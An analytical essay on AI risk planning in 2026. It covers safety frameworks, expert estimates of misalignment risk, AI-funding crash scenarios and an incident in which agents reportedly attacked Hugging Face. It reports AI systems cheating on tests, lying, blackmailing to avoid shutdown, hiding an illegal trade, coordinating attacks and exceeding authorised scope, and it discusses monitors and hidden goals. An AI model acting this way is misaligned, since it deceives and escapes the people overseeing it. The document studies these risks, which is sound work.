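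The rule applies when the world has become more dangerous, not when the threat has declined. It assumes that one company's safeguards achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere. That can be correct. If a rival gives away a model that can write cyberattacks, attackers gain little from using OpenAI's. But if two companies each need only stay slightly safer than the least careful one, both can end up much less safe than when they started.

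The five criteria could serve as a test for removing a category, because a risk must meet all of them to qualify. Better vaccines, for instance, might make a biological attack less severe or easier to contain. The net new criterion is less likely to rule out a risk merely because AI help has become common, since its baseline is the tools of 2021, not last year's models. But OpenAI has not specified what evidence would show that a risk no longer meets a criterion, or who outside the company should check that evidence. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on advice from a Safety Advisory Group whose members they appoint, although the company's board can reverse it.

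OpenAI's frameworks have a similar gap for individual models. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither framework explains how OpenAI would reverse that decision if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The governance framework commits OpenAI to recording the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. In assumption-based planning, such conditions are called signposts, and here they indicate when to tighten safeguards. OpenAI has made no commitment to record what would justify loosening them.

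METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies, but in February 2026 version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Semafor* and *Transformer* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may tell outsiders more about the dangers. However, Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, and a competitor's progress is not evidence that a threat has shrunk.

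In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies had looked at much the same evidence and made opposite choices, which suggests that a company's choice of threats depends heavily on how it defines severe harm. Google DeepMind describes its framework as open to revision as its understanding improves, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to have stated what finding would justify removing a risk from its list.

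European law goes further, although not for the most severe risks. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Article 51 lets the European Commission raise or lower that threshold and tells it to keep the figure in line with the state of the art, a standard based more on technology than on danger. If the Commission has individually designated a model as posing systemic risk, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new and detailed reasons.

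The Act's clearest test for lifting rules is in Article 7, which concerns high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The Commission may remove a use from the list only if it no longer poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. These conditions leave a lot to judgement, but the Commission must consider both. The AI companies have not bound themselves to consider either before they drop a category.

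On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, and according to a People Matters article with the same title, OpenAI would adjust them as confidence in safety techniques increased.

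It will be hard to agree on when confidence is justified unless developers first decide what evidence would justify it. One possible source of evidence is a trial in which independent testers try to get a model's forbidden actions past a monitor. If all of 1,000 separate attempts failed, the true success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 0.3%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no successes would be under 5%. That would be useful evidence for relaxing a limit, but it would provide little evidence about methods the testers had not tried. A developer whose models made 10,000 such attempts a year could also still expect up to 30 to succeed.

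## Falling estimates of misalignment risk and the incidents of 2026

Misalignment is the dominant risk for much of AI safety research. In the 2010s many researchers feared that humanity would face extinction unless it aligned the first highly capable system on the first attempt. By early 2026 some of them thought the danger was much smaller. In January David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, had left his AI safety job the month before. He saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

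Neither Dalrymple nor Garriga-Alonso was protecting his job. Dalrymple had been running a programme that treated advanced AI as too dangerous to use without containment, and Garriga-Alonso warned that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. Their independence is a reason to examine their arguments, which may still be wrong.

### Learning human values from text

The case for optimism starts with how developers train language models. In 2019 prominent AI researchers were still debating whether anyone could get an AI system to understand human values. AlphaGo Zero, one of the best-known systems of the time, had mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. Language models instead start by learning to predict vast quantities of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer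 that the resulting model understands human values "fairly innately".

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models mostly act on those values too. He discusses a test in which a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information and then covered it up. He thinks the model inferred that its managers wanted the trade, because they had put it under pressure while leaving themselves room to deny responsibility. The rate of such behaviour rose to nearly 100% when the testers' instructions strongly encouraged it and fell to nearly 0% when they strongly discouraged it. If the model was only guessing at ambiguous wishes, a more capable model should guess better.

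A commenter replied by citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5. The model cheated 35% of the time on impossible programming tasks, even when the prompt told it to report such tasks instead of writing code to fool the tests. The instruction was clear, so misunderstanding cannot explain all of the misbehaviour.

Dalrymple makes a stronger claim than Garriga-Alonso. In a January 2026 debate with Gabriel Alfour, published as *Dialogue*, he argued that recent models have learned what goodness is, rather than just reflecting human opinions about it. He accepts that a system could be a brilliant strategist without being moral, but he thinks the most efficient way to build a strategist involves teaching it nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, which makes it much easier to get the system to behave well. Alfour answered that neither people nor models have discovered a general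 concept of goodness. He said that human moral intuitions fail outside familiar situations and that models give contradictory answers depending on how people word the question.

Dalrymple's evidence is hard for others to assess. He conceded that models still often try to deceive their users, and blamed this partly on the adversarial instructions that companies give them. He also said that he had regained his confidence by talking to models about goodness, which he knew would make some people suspicious. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a model that had learned to say what thoughtful people approve of would impress them in conversation whether or not it would act well when the stakes were high.

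Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses, accepts part of the optimists' case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He revisits three ways that, in early 2024, he thought training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model.

| Possible source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, as he saw it in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
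|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers have done little such training, and it remains his main concern |

The good news about pretraining therefore mostly concerns the danger that worried Hubinger least. He worried most about training models for commercially valuable long-term work, such as running a company for years. This training would reward a model for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. Enough of it could produce an agent with its own long-term goals, which would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. Training corrects only detectable behaviour, so the hidden goals would survive.

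Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also believes that models inherit humanlike motivations from pretraining, but he has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

### Gradual progress and correctable mistakes

The optimists also expect to have time to learn. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next.

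In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls that in early 2025 several companies' models were cheating on tests, lying and, in experiments, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. He was worried enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI system puts the model in a situation such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave, and another judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November that year. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing, and Leike now says that his memo "didn't age well".

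The models might only have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic looked into this and found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated. When the company removed the data, the model became less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, the model should have scored worse. This is some of the best evidence that a form of misalignment has really declined, although Leike calls the audits "very imperfect" and says he can't speak for other companies' models.

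But Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, doubt that this success will carry over to much more capable systems. Leike wrote in January 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. A person could still read what a model had done, decide whether it had misbehaved, try a fix and check the result. Hubinger points out that this process fails once a system's work is too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt told Transformer, "Once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down."

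The disagreement is about how much the behaviour of weaker models reveals about stronger ones. The midpoint of Dalrymple's range fell from 45% to 6.5%. A drop that large is justified only if the evidence is about twelve times as likely in a world where AI does not cause extinction as in one where it does. Today's well-behaved models are evidence of that strength only if models on the way to a catastrophe would nearly always behave worse by now. Hubinger thinks such models could behave much as today's do. If the chance of such good behaviour were, say, 95% in the safe world and 80% in the dangerous one, an estimate of 45% should fall only to about 41%.

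By the summer, people were already finding some AI work harder to check. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, noted in July that an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture. Even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Experts can check a proof, but they would struggle to read thousands of documents of that length for signs of bad intent.

Leike proposes building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to align its successors. He thinks this is close, since researchers can still understand a system that works at their own level. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves, because the automated researcher might need more time than a race between companies allows, and building a trustworthy one may require solving some of those problems first. Leike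 also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on helping people supervise tasks with no clear right answer. Greenblatt was more encouraged, because the basic methods for overseeing stronger systems had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes the danger in handing alignment from one system to the next. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AI systems help build their successors, and thinks it is very unlikely to stay level. In a hypothetical example, if each model passes on 90% of its predecessor's misalignment, only 35% of the original remains after ten generations. If each passes on 110%, misalignment rises to 2.6 times the original. Developers would have to measure misalignment very accurately to tell these two cases apart after a single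 generation.

### What the incidents showed

All these arguments predate the news, in July 2026, that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Barak published his essay only days earlier. He argued that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He concluded that one model can monitor another, because the two have different instructions and no shared agenda that would lead them to collude.

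The attack fits the first part of his description, because the agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test would score them, which was still connected to their task. The second part looks weaker. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days investigating how a swarm of agents had coordinated the attack, and found that some agents had given up their own tasks to gather information for the others. These agents all had similar assignments, so the attack does not show that a monitor would join the models it watches. But developers can no longer assume that keeping agents apart is enough to stop them from cooperating.

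OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. The company had planned to release the model in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that it had put the release on hold. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Garriga-Alonso had written that every new release seemed to reduce one common kind of cheating, but this new model reportedly failed tests of a basic kind of obedience, even though OpenAI had spent the summer tightening its safeguards.

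Optimists can fairly say that the tests worked, since OpenAI found the problem and kept the model from the public, but withholding a model doesn't repair it. A later version that behaved well in tests its developers had not used to correct it would be better evidence for optimism. The episode is also limited evidence for pessimism, because the failure was visible, while Hubinger's greatest fear is a model that hides its aims. OpenAI may also have made its tests stricter after July, in which case GPT-6.1 Astra could have failed tests that an equally misaligned model would have passed in the spring.

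Dalrymple became more optimistic during 2026. The show notes to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 12 July episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, quote him as putting the risk below 5%. He does not appear to have published a new estimate since the July attack became public. In the episode, he answered worries about occasional betrayal by proposing large coalitions of AI systems in which no single defector would matter. The attack is a problem for this idea because many agents misbehaved together. However, Dalrymple wants the coalition to include different models with different instructions, which might make joint misbehavior less likely.

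Garriga-Alonso has added a correction to a footnote about the ethics of insider trading, calling his original remark "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". The correction is undated and explains why he changed his mind about insider trading, but not what he now doubts in the rest of the post, so it shouldn't be read as a response to the attack. Other people became more worried. In August 2026, the blogger Liam Robins wrote in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that he had raised his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. Two decimal places overstate the precision of an estimate that changed so much in that time.

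Whether misalignment risk has declined depends on the type of risk. Blackmail and similar behaviour seem to have become genuinely rarer in Anthropic's models, because the company changed how it trained them. Companies may also see few incidents in their products because filters and monitors suppress them, in which case the decline is only apparent. The July attack began in a test with such safeguards reduced. Developers have hardly begun the training that Hubinger expects to produce hidden long-term goals, so that risk is largely untested, and its absence so far is also only an apparent decline.

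Dalrymple's lower estimate may correct an earlier mistake rather than reflect a decline in the risk. If models were always going to learn good values from human text, the danger was never as large as he had feared. A planner should treat that differently from a danger that has fallen and could return. But part of his optimism depends on choices that companies can reverse. He thinks rewarding models for passing automated checks makes them more deceptive, and that companies will avoid this because misaligned products don't sell. That protection would weaken if customers couldn't detect the deception.

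### Dividing work by difficulty

A research funder who doesn't know how hard alignment will be can pay for work that would help at several levels of difficulty. Hubinger uses a scale by Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, which compares the difficulty of alignment with that of building a steam engine, landing people on the Moon in the Apollo programme, and settling P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The problem is at the steam-engine level if developers only have to remove bad behaviour they can easily detect, and Hubinger expects them to succeed in that case. But he thinks there is a substantial chance that alignment is as hard as Apollo.

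Anthropic had planned in a similar way in 2023, when it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods would largely suffice, and the company could focus on misuse and the social effects of AI. In the intermediate one, safety would take a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody could make very advanced AI safe, so the company's job would be to collect evidence of this and warn the world. The company proposed a portfolio of research that would be useful across these scenarios.

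A simple rule for such a portfolio is to divide researchers in proportion to the probability of each level of difficulty. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy but still needs work, and a 5% chance that it will happen by default. The rule would assign 75% of researchers to the hard problem and 20% to the easy one. Alignment that happens by default would need no researchers, so the funder can split the remaining 5% between the other two groups.

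Whether the rule is good depends on how quickly extra researchers become less useful. Let *x* be the share of researchers who work on the hard problem, and let *f*(*s*) be the benefit of assigning a share *s* to a problem if that problem turns out to be the real one. The funder should choose *x* to maximize 0.75*f*(*x*) + 0.20*f*(1 − *x*). At the best division, moving one more researcher in either direction would gain nothing.

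| Benefit from a share *x* | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *x* | 100% | 0% |
| Square root of *x* | 93% | 7% |
| Logarithm of *x* | 79% | 21% |
| −1/*x*, where extra researchers lose their value even faster | 66% | 34% |

Allocating researchers in proportion to probability is therefore right only if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of a team adds the same benefit. With square-root returns, doubling a team multiplies its benefit by about 1.4, and the easy problem should get only a third as many researchers as it would under proportional allocation.

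The table also assumes that a researcher can do equally valuable work on either problem, but the hard problem may be so difficult that extra people make little difference. If work on the easy problem were four times as productive, the logarithmic shares would become about 48% for the hard problem and 52% for the easy one. These shares describe the best division of the whole field, but an individual's best career choice also depends on where researchers already work.

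A funder with a portfolio can respond to good news without abandoning work on the old danger. If the funder came to believe that the chances were 40% hard, 40% easy and 20% solved by default, the hard problem's share of researchers would fall from 79% to 50% with logarithmic returns. The formula assumes a fixed number of researchers, so the funder would still have to decide whether the larger chance of a solution by default was a reason to employ fewer of them.

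### Planning by political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five situations by how hard people will try to reduce that risk, though the last, Plan E, is hardly a plan.

| Plan | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Invest heavily in safety for ten years while AI advances slowly under control |
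| B | The US government | Secure one to three years of lead time for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hand over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Use limited computing to reduce the risk and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

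Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. On those figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 6.8 points. Few technical projects could plausibly reduce it by as much. Russell similarly argues that safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation.

Greenblatt's 7% falls within Dalrymple's January estimate of 5–8%, but Greenblatt's figure assumes ten years of international cooperation, while Dalrymple's assumed no further progress on alignment. They were also estimating different events, since an AI takeover need not kill everyone.

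Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Preparing only for the most cooperative world would leave those people with little they could use if governments failed to act. But Plan C needs a company with a clear lead. Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer commits it to pause if it lacks such a lead, and if two companies are level, neither can delay for months without falling behind. In a close race, even a company that takes misalignment seriously could end up following Plan D.

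In July 2026, Greenblatt and the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, published a positive vision that is also called Plan A, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Zvi notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasters for 2025. That record is a reason to take his short-term predictions seriously, but nobody can score a 7% chance of takeover in the same way.

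### What would remain if misalignment were solved

If developers did solve misalignment, other dangers would take its place. Most of Dalrymple's remaining 5% already concerns such dangers. He lists the possibility that he is wrong about the wisdom of AI models, but also a catastrophic biological attack, a military first strike with an unproven weapon, a clash between two violent coalitions, and competition for land between solar farms and food crops.

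Barak worries particularly about a few people taking control of a country. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or tell the press. A government that replaced its officials with obedient AI systems would lose that check. Better alignment could make this danger worse if it made the systems reliably do whatever their operators wanted.

Anthropic tries to train its models not to assist illegitimate seizures of power. Barak approves of the intention but doesn't think a democracy should depend on it. A model working inside a secret government system may have too little information about the outside world to recognise a seizure of power, and he doesn't want an AI system to leak classified information on its own judgement. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens strong AI systems to monitor the government.

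Efforts to prevent misuse can concentrate power. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations makes it harder for criminals to use them, but also gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else. Barak thinks wide access to AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but he is less sure about biology. A funder that responded to good news about alignment by moving all its money into restricting access could therefore concentrate power further.

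If advanced AI turns out badly, Barak's best guess is a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures add up and nobody can point to a single cause. Garriga-Alonso's list of problems to work on next includes several that could contribute to such an outcome. He fears that economic incentives could destroy much of what people value, that factory farming could continue and spread, and that people could mistreat digital minds if AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter morally. An AI system that faithfully does what people ask will not prevent these harms if people ask for the wrong things.

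Researchers disagree about whether studying such problems now would help. Sceptics point out that philosophers have argued over similar questions for centuries, so a new research programme is unlikely to settle them within a decade. They would rather gain time, perhaps by pausing AI development at about human level and using human-level systems to help find answers. Others reply that if people could eventually solve these problems, human-level AI could too, so the main task is to make sure somebody uses it to do so. But a good answer may not change what people do. Many philosophers already think factory farming is wrong, and most people still buy its products.

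The case for acting early is strongest where a mistake would be hard to reverse. People who had used AI to seize power could block later attempts to remove them, so legal limits have to be in place beforehand. Barak notes that existing laws did not anticipate AI surveillance or automated decisions on a huge scale, and that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch. Lawmakers can start to correct this without settling deep philosophical questions. The moral status of digital minds may take much longer to work out, and until then governments and companies could at least avoid commitments that are hard to undo, such as permanently denying those minds legal protection.

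## Planning for a slowdown or crash in AI

The danger from misalignment could also shrink without anyone solving alignment. If progress stalls or investors stop paying, developers may never do much of the training that worries Hubinger most. Researchers call a long slump in AI funding and progress an "AI winter".

In late 2026 investors began to ask whether an AI slowdown or crash was coming. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October. On 25 November it briefly fell 20% below that level, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). But AI companies' shares can collapse while their models keep improving, so a planner needs to know whether a slowdown is in the companies' share prices or in the technology itself.

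### Four kinds of slowdown

In a technical plateau, new models stop being much better than old ones. In a financial crash, investors and lenders withdraw their money. In a deliberate pause, developers or governments stop some training to reduce danger. With slower adoption, people and businesses adopt AI more slowly than its developers expected, however capable it is.

| | Risks that would fall | Risks that would stay | Risks that might grow |
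|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Loss of control over much more capable models | Misuse of released models | Misuse by more people, as rivals catch up and prices fall |
| Financial crash | Dangers that depend on ever larger training runs | Misuse of released models | Cuts to safety teams; control of AI by the few companies that survive |
| Deliberate pause | Accidents in training, and dangers from the next models while the pause lasts | Misuse of released models | A lead for developers who do not pause; a sudden jump when training restarts |
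| Slower adoption | Sudden job losses; failures in services that rely on AI | Dangers from models that developers use internally | Poor preparation, because few people see what the models can do |

A slowdown would not remove the models that people already have. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy can keep using it. Criminals could also do more with the same model as they learned how to use it.

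A crash might even help some AI research. Remmelt (2025), in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that campaigners should get ready to exploit one. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a slump would leave cloud companies with spare chips and make computing cheap, because AI companies can cut research spending quickly while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. Remmelt conceded that he had overlooked this, and worried that researchers with cheap computing and no pressure to release products might invent more efficient kinds of AI.

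One kind of slowdown can also cause another. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI and chip shares fell worldwide after Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development, though chip shares recovered within about a week. Another of Remmelt's commenters described a vicious circle in which disappointing models drive investors away, companies cut costs, and the next models disappoint too.

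### The pace of progress in late 2026

Measured capability showed no plateau up to September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the index's September update. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier, so the recent pace was at least as fast. METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has become less useful. It reached at least 16 hours in the spring, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

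OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, but this was far from an industry-wide halt, and any effect on capability would show only in later models. OpenAI has struggled to increase sales since September, largely because of the "lackluster debut" of its next model, GPT-6.2, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. Weak sales would suggest a plateau only if customers found the model too much like the last one, and they may instead have found it too expensive or too restricted.

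Adoption has grown faster than profits. In August McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

The financial trouble is clearer. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) argues that the November sell-off reflected investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, rather than of AI itself. He cites a European Central Bank finding that most of the big American cloud companies now spend more on AI than they earn in cash from their operations, so they increasingly borrow the difference. Bank for International Settlements figures in Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* also show that more than half of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies. Yet the chipmaker Nvidia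 had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year before. Customers were still buying chips, but some were borrowing to do so while interest rates were rising.

### Forecasts of a slowdown and of continued speed

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, has long doubted the present approach and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. AGI here means AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

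Some people who expect rapid progress also think it could end abruptly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, points out that the cost of the largest training run rose about 300-fold in the five years from 2020. Another 300-fold rise would make a single run cost about $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies can afford. He therefore expects something like an AI winter if AI has not transformed the economy by the end of the decade.

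Anthropic said in June 2026 that, if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies gain when investors believe such predictions, which is a reason to check them against outside measurements. Epoch's index supports the claim that progress has been fast, but it can't show that the pace will last.

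These forecasts are partly compatible. Progress could slow in 2027, as Ord expects, and still produce an automated researcher in 2028 if AI systems are already close to that level. Planners can take a slowdown seriously without assuming it will happen. The UK government, for example, included a slower future, Slow Burn, among its scenarios for 2030.

### How a crash could hurt AI safety work

In *AI stocks could crash* (2024), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that AI safety organisations are vulnerable to a fall in AI share prices. Options prices at the time implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would more than halve within a year. Todd thought a crash could halve the wealth of AI safety donors, make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists, and make AI policy seem less urgent for some years. He also thought the public reaction would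 be partly irrational. A 50% fall in AI shares might push back his own estimate of when transformative AI will arrive by a couple of years, but it would barely change his view of how much money safety deserves.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, which together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 72% of the first total and 54% of the second. The totals are rough because some funders give through others and Coefficient's 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general. The funders' own money comes from varied sources, as five of them show.

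| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not stated | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none of them major AI companies or their staff |
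| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, says he and Tuna moved that stake to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally. This addresses a conflict of interest, but any grants from the stake will still depend on Anthropic's share price. Coefficient Giving has gone further and will immediately pass the shares from its new investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

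Future money will probably be even more exposed. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that a new wave of giving will create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, mostly through the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web notes that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same few companies.

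Anthropic's listing in November shows how quickly such wealth can change. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the charitable commitments of the company and its staff were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. At the low of $73.85 six days later, they would have been worth about $121 billion. That money is for charity in general, and most of the staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The estimate excludes the founders' revocable pledge to give away 80% of their equity.

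Safety organisations are already preparing to grow. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes preparations for "even larger growth in 2027 and 2028". Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. An organisation that hires in expectation of new grants can run short of money if those grants don't arrive, even if its existing grants never fall.

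Todd was right that donors' wealth depends heavily on AI companies, but there is no clear sign yet that the sell-off has cut safety budgets. AI shares also do not all move together. Anthropic's shares reached a new record on 4 December, as the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4%, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue KI-Sorgen belasten Nasdaq* (2026).

Some donors hold AI shares on purpose, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares should rise and the donor will have more to spend on safety. The strategy also works well if technical progress stalls, because the donor will have less money but safety work will need less. It fails if lenders panic while models keep improving, because the donor loses money while the danger remains. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a worse possibility, that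 AI shares would crash because AI had gone badly wrong, just when donations were most needed.

Selling the shares also has drawbacks. One of Todd's commenters urged donors to sell because a stake in AI companies could make them reluctant to support a pause. Todd took the conflict of interest seriously, but replied that other investments would probably fall in the same crash, and that donors without AI shares would miss enormous gains if AI transformed the economy. *Most donors get risk wrong* argues that large donors should take more risk with their grants and less with their wealth. Many of Anthropic's staff did the reverse with their wealth in April 2026, when they kept shares they could have sold.

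### Credibility after a crash

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the greater danger is to experts' reputations. In *Bubble Politics*, he argued after the release of GPT-5 in 2025 that most experts on advanced AI had earned their credibility by being right that it would progress faster than expected. If markets fell, politicians might conclude that those experts had been wrong, even if the models kept improving. He was already hearing policymakers ask what it meant that GPT-5 was "a flop".

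Some sceptics treat financial trouble as evidence about the technology. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that the signs of a bubble also count against claims that AGI is near. It cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely that scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) would lead to AGI. The survey is relevant to the technology's prospects, but the essay also claims that AI can do little of practical value for businesses. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's sales, which ran at about $50 billion a year even in a disappointing quarter.

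A warning's credibility after an AI crash depends on what it predicted. The July 2026 incident would still support a warning that AI agents might escape a test and attack another company, even if Nvidia's shares fell. A prediction that AI would replace most office workers by 2027 would be harder to defend.

There is no clear sign that policy has lost urgency either. In November, while AI shares were falling, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. But the sell-off was only weeks old, and the summer's incidents were still fresh in memory. Todd was worried about a loss of interest lasting years, which a few weeks of news can't rule out.

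### Would a crash make room for restrictions?

Remmelt hopes for the opposite effect. He argues that a crash would leave AI companies short of money, their executives distracted and the press hostile, so campaigners could win restrictions that the companies would otherwise block. He would rather use this opportunity than wait for a disaster, which might kill many people and would involve more dangerous AI.

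His argument depends on the companies being politically weak after a crash, which is doubtful. Several of Remmelt's commenters expected the largest technology companies to survive and buy or rescue the smaller ones. Leicht thinks developers have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing. Governments may also protect companies they consider important. President Trump intervened to keep Jensen Huang in charge of Nvidia during a scandal, although dpa-AFX reports that Trump later signalled limits to his support.

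The events of November also happened in a different order. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in several states backed measures to delay or restrict data centres in the midterm elections, and that AI shares fell afterwards. Campaigners evidently did not need a crash to win votes. The backlash may instead have helped to cause the sell-off, which *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (The Standard, 2026) also attributes to Nvidia's troubles and worries about debt.

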